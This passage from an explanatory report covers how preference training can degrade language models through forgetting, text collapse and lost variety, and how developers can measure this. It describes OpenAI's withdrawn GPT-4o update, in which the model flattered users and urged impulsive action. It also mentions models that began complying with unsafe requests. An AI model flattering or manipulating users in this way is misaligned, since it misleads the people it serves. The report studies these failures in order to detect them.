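The log-probabilities of preferred answers would have revealed the displacement in the refusal experiment. Hugging Face's library already logs their change from the reference model, multiplied by β. In the invented example, that value would be −2 even though the accuracy for the pair is perfect. But these log-probabilities don't show whether better or worse answers gained probability. Someone had to sample answers and have a judge count the refusals to learn that the models had begun to comply with unsafe requests.

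A collapse may also not show up in the log-probabilities at all. In Gemma 2 9B, preferred answers became slightly more likely, yet 11 of 12 saved samples kept cycling through forms of "crash". A standard repetition count didn't detect this because the word forms varied, but counting word stems did. Counting the most frequent tokens in the generated text would have been enough to detect "textt".

After SimPO training at the base budget, the Llama 2 base model's answers turned into strings of unrelated words. By repetition counts, these answers looked almost entirely healthy, so detecting the damage required an outside judge. The judge preferred the original base model's answers on about nine prompts in ten.

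A judge that sees only finished answers would miss a token that becomes dominant only after the answer ends. Li and colleagues found such cases by feeding existing answers to the model and checking which tokens gained probability at each position. Shi and colleagues recommend tracking how much probability the ten most likely tokens hold during training and how evenly they share it. If either value starts to fall, output quality may soon fall too.

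The shared offset can give an even earlier warning. In seven of nine lineages, the token that later took over was already among the eight with the largest boost, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues identified this signal only after the runs had finished, so nobody has yet shown that a developer can use it to decide when to stop.

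## Choosing measurements for a model update

A developer has to choose tests before knowing what an update has damaged, and may then have to decide what to do about conflicting results. OpenAI faced such a conflict in April 2025 and later published an account of its decision.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour, called sycophancy, is neither forgetting nor mode collapse, but the case shows how a developer weighed good average results against other evidence.

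OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that generally looked good in offline evaluations and that a small number of users seemed to like in an A/B test. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

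Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' doubts. But OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case can't show how far to trust such doubts in general. The lack of a sycophancy test was a clearer mistake. A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have made up for it, because if users like being agreed with, testing more of them only measures that preference more precisely. The A/B tests also partly measured what training had optimised, since the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards and the tests counted the same kind of ratings.

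Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a failure like this "incidental" when a suitable measurement exists but nobody has used it. Most of the losses in the eight cases fit this description.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | What the average pooled | What the model lost | What revealed it | What that measurement misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu: GPT upgrades | Test questions | Reliable answers to single questions | 50 answers per question | Most shifts under 15 points, and their cause | 135,000 answers |
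| Harmon and colleagues: open models | Benchmark items | Particular facts | Paired right and wrong answers | Whether knowledge is erased or hidden | At least three runs per version |
| Thede and colleagues: legal training | Tasks | Multilingual skill, coverage | A profile of 19 measures | Losses that cancel within a measure | 28 benchmarks, three runs each, partly with a judge model |
| Ryan and colleagues: global users | Languages and dialects | Accuracy in Bengali | Separate group scores | Groups without labels | Labels and enough items per group |
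| Yue and colleagues: RLVR | Single tries | Rare correct solutions | pass@k | Whether a user could pick out the right answer | 128 to 1,024 answers per problem |
| Karouzos and colleagues: Olmo 3 | Judgements of single stories | Different kinds of story | Distances between answers | Differences in style | 16 answers per prompt |
| Dierking and colleagues: one-sided training | Rewards | The ability to take the other side | Opposite instructions for one question | Arguments the model can still make in free text | Questions with both sides labelled |
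| Li and colleagues: preference ranking | Comparisons of existing answers | Readable text | Free generation | A bad token that takes over after the answer ends | Hundreds of generated answers |

More test questions would help find lost facts or a language the model handles poorly, but not lost variety, lost steerability or collapsed text. Which tests are worth running depends on how people will use the model.

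Developers intend some changes, such as shorter answers or more caution with vague requests. They should write these down before they see the results, because almost any change can look deliberate afterwards.

A model may also fail a test because of the format of its answer rather than a lack of ability, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on IFBench. A clearer prompt or a more tolerant scoring program may fix a format error. Scoring each answer both strictly and loosely takes almost no extra work, because it needs no new answers.

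### Whether a net gain is real

In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the update lost 60 correct answers and gained 80. McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It sets aside the 860 questions on which the two versions had the same result. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 140 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test divides the net gain by the standard deviation expected under that assumption:

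z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost) = 20 / √140 ≈ 1.7

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.3 to +4.3 points, so even the net gain is uncertain.

The total number of answers lost and gained matters as much as the net gain. A net gain of 20 gives a z of 3.2 if 10 answers were lost and 30 gained, but 0.8 if 280 were lost and 300 gained. Pairing the results by question also makes the test more sensitive. A developer who knew only the two totals, 700 and 720, and treated them as results on separate sets of questions would get a z of about 1.0.

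*Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports counts from models trained on formal reasoning problems. With 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. The z of 3.0 is good evidence of a difference, but the net gain is only 17 out of about 7,250 problems, or 0.2 percentage points. With 9 billion parameters, the corresponding counts were 13 and 8, giving a z of only 1.1.

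Even a z of 3 would not make the lost answers harmless, and finding them still requires repeated answers to each question.

### How many items a group needs

A group with 50 items and 70% accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 points

so the 95% interval for its accuracy extends about 13 points either way. Pairing helps here too. If 14% of the answers change between versions, as in the invented test, about 7 of the 50 items change and the standard error of the group's net change is about 5.3 points. A loss of 5 points would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

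Testing many groups adds false alarms. If nothing has changed in 20 groups and the developer tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to have changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the developer would test each group at the 0.25% level. A change then has to exceed about 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.0, which makes real losses easier to miss. A practical compromise is to name a few important groups in advance, screen the rest with a more lenient test, and use new items to retest any group with an alarming result.

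A developer should also avoid treating "no significant loss" as proof of safety, because a very small test hardly ever finds a significant loss. It is better to set the largest tolerable loss in advance and require the confidence interval to exclude anything worse. To have an 80% chance of clearing an unchanged group with a limit of 5 points, the test needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.14 / 0.05² ≈ 440 items

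where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance. But if a model has to pass nine such tests and the results are independent, an unchanged model would pass all nine only 13% of the time. With 1,000 items per test, that rises to about 90%. Strict rules based on small samples would block most harmless updates, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

### Why easy benchmarks show little change

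When models have nearly mastered a benchmark, few of its questions can readily show a modest change. At the rate Xu and Wu found for MMLU-Pro, a 1,000-question test would contain only about 67 such questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval did better in the same screening, but each had only 8 usable questions out of 30. Harder questions do not always help, since a hard version of SuperGPQA had 7 usable questions while the ordinary version had 13.

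Easy questions are still useful for detecting severe damage. A customer-service model that can no longer state the shop's opening hours after an update has a serious problem, although that question wouldn't detect smaller changes.

### A test plan for a customer-service model

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers in English, German, Spanish and Polish. The model can look up orders, issue refunds, suggest gifts and write database queries for the staff. The shop has trained a new version on its employees' preferences between answers and is deciding whether to release it.

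The first decision is which candidate model to test. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings on simulated airline, retail and banking service. One setting reduced the banking score to 0.01, and another caused severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks. An increase in the likelihood of correct answers, relative to the reference model, was the best guide for choosing a candidate. Preference margin and ranking accuracy were less informative.

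A general average may not separate the candidates either. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), all the runs on unfiltered data ended 1.4 to 1.6 points below the starting model's average on six general benchmarks, but their accuracy on the task they were trained for differed by more than 10 points. The shop should choose its candidate on one set of requests and run the final tests on another, because the winner's score on the first set will partly reflect luck.

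The table gives an invented plan for the final tests. Where the plan sets a maximum loss in points, the 95% confidence interval for the loss must exclude anything larger.

| Measurement | Answers per version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Paired results on 1,000 past requests in each language | 4,000 | Loss of at most 2 points overall and 5 in any language |
| Profile of five skills, with 1,000 items each | 5,000 | Loss of at most 5 points in any skill |
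| 50 answers to each of 200 essential requests | 10,000 | No reliable loss of 20 points or more on any request |
| pass@16 on 300 database queries | 4,800 | Loss of at most 5 points |
| 16 answers to each of 100 requests for gift ideas | 1,600 | At least 80% as many different acceptable ideas as before |
| 200 requests, each with two opposite instructions | 400 | The model follows both instructions on at least 95% |
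| Free generation in ordinary conversations | 1,000 | No broken answers |

This comes to 26,800 answers per version, compared with the 45,000 that Xu and Wu collected for each GPT model. Most of the answers come from repeating the same requests, but having people label requests and judge gift ideas may cost more.

The four sets of requests give the overall comparison and the score for each language. The shop should weight the overall score by its traffic, because equal numbers of test items would otherwise make Polish count as much as English. If it has too few past requests in Polish, it can have more written or accept a less certain result, but it should report the number of Polish requests beside the score.

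The five skills are correct refunds, use of the order system, required formats, long conversations and appropriate refusals. Thede and colleagues count a relative fall of 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate and 10% to 20% as major, which is a starting point for setting thresholds. A shop shouldn't apply one scale to everything, because a 4% fall in the use of bullet points is trivial, while the same fall in correct refunds could be expensive.

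**Repeated answers.** The 200 requests should include some that did not go from right to wrong in the paired test, because a single answer per request misses many real losses. Even 50 answers can be too few to establish a loss. If the old version checks a customer's identity 50 times out of 50 and the new one 45 times, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06. No shop could accept skipping one identity check in ten, so a single skipped check should stop the release until someone has investigated it.

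A program can test 16 candidate database queries and keep one that works, so pass@16 matches the actual use. Customers get only one reply, so consistency matters more for them. A useful measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. One DPO model in *Sequent-Prover* had an average success rate of 60%, but it solved 72% of the problems at least once in four tries and only 44% in all four.

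**Variety.** The shop wants different gift ideas but the same refund rule every time. Someone therefore has to judge which answers are acceptable before counting how many differ, because an automatic score can't make this distinction. On questions about contested values, the variety of Karouzos and colleagues' final Think model fell by 78%, but its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. They could not tell whether these contradictions were different opinions or incoherence. A steady accuracy score doesn't rule out lost variety either. Bajaj reports second-hand that one system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5.

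**Steerability.** The paired instructions might ask for a formal and an informal reply, or for cheap and expensive gifts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that a single default can't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. The shop has fewer customers, but some will also want something other than the default.

In a **free generation** test, the model should write complete answers with the same settings that customers will get. A complete collapse like the one Li and colleagues found is easy to spot, but milder damage is not. With the training method in *Style-Debiased DPO*, 2.8% of answers reached the length limit at the best checkpoint and 14% at the final one, and one answer repeated a phrase 113 times. Even if none of the shop's 1,000 answers is broken, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000 conversations.

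### Who decides when results conflict

Suppose the new version gains 3 points overall but loses 6 in Polish. No statistical test can determine whether that is acceptable. Before the tests begin, the shop should name who will decide, and it should not be the engineer who trained the model. For example, the head of customer service could decide on ordinary trade-offs after hearing from the Polish-speaking staff, while a compliance officer could block any version that skips identity checks. The shop might also keep the old version for Polish customers, if it can afford to run both.

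The right limit depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Bajaj proposes separate failure budgets for critical decisions, customer-facing services, internal tools and experiments. By that logic, the shop could be strict about refunds and relaxed about gift ideas. Whoever approves an exception should record the reason, because a limit offers little protection if people can quietly change it after seeing the results.

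Testers should be able to raise doubts that no planned test covers. OpenAI now says it will block a launch because of such doubts even when the A/B results look good. A smaller company could turn each doubt into a specific test. If a tester finds the new version too agreeable, the staff could write 100 messages in which the customer is wrong about a rule and count how often each version agrees with the customer.

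The tests should also use the exact version that will go live. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy together. After the release, the shop should keep the old version ready. OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days, changed the model's instructions that night, and then took about 24 hours to fully restore the previous version.

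### What developers report

OpenAI admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes for the GPT-4o update, and promised to describe the known limitations of later updates, including small ones. That would help customers, but the promise does not commit the company to counting lost answers or measuring variety, and a developer can only list the limitations it has looked for. In the same account, OpenAI says that its system cards, the documents it publishes with major releases, describe its safety testing, but a model can pass safety tests and still break a customer's software.

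Averages also misled OpenAI in the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, though about usage rather than answer quality. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in July 2026 that the team had focused on average and median usage before the launch and missed cases of much heavier use.

Lambert and colleagues' full results for Tülu 3 show that the MATH score fell, but not which problems the model stopped solving. A developer already has the answers from both versions, so without running new tests it could also report how many correct answers the model gained and lost on each benchmark. Group scores, repeated answers and measures of variety would require more work.

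Thede and colleagues compared 13 earlier studies of forgetting and found that none had tested tool use, citations or consistency across a conversation.
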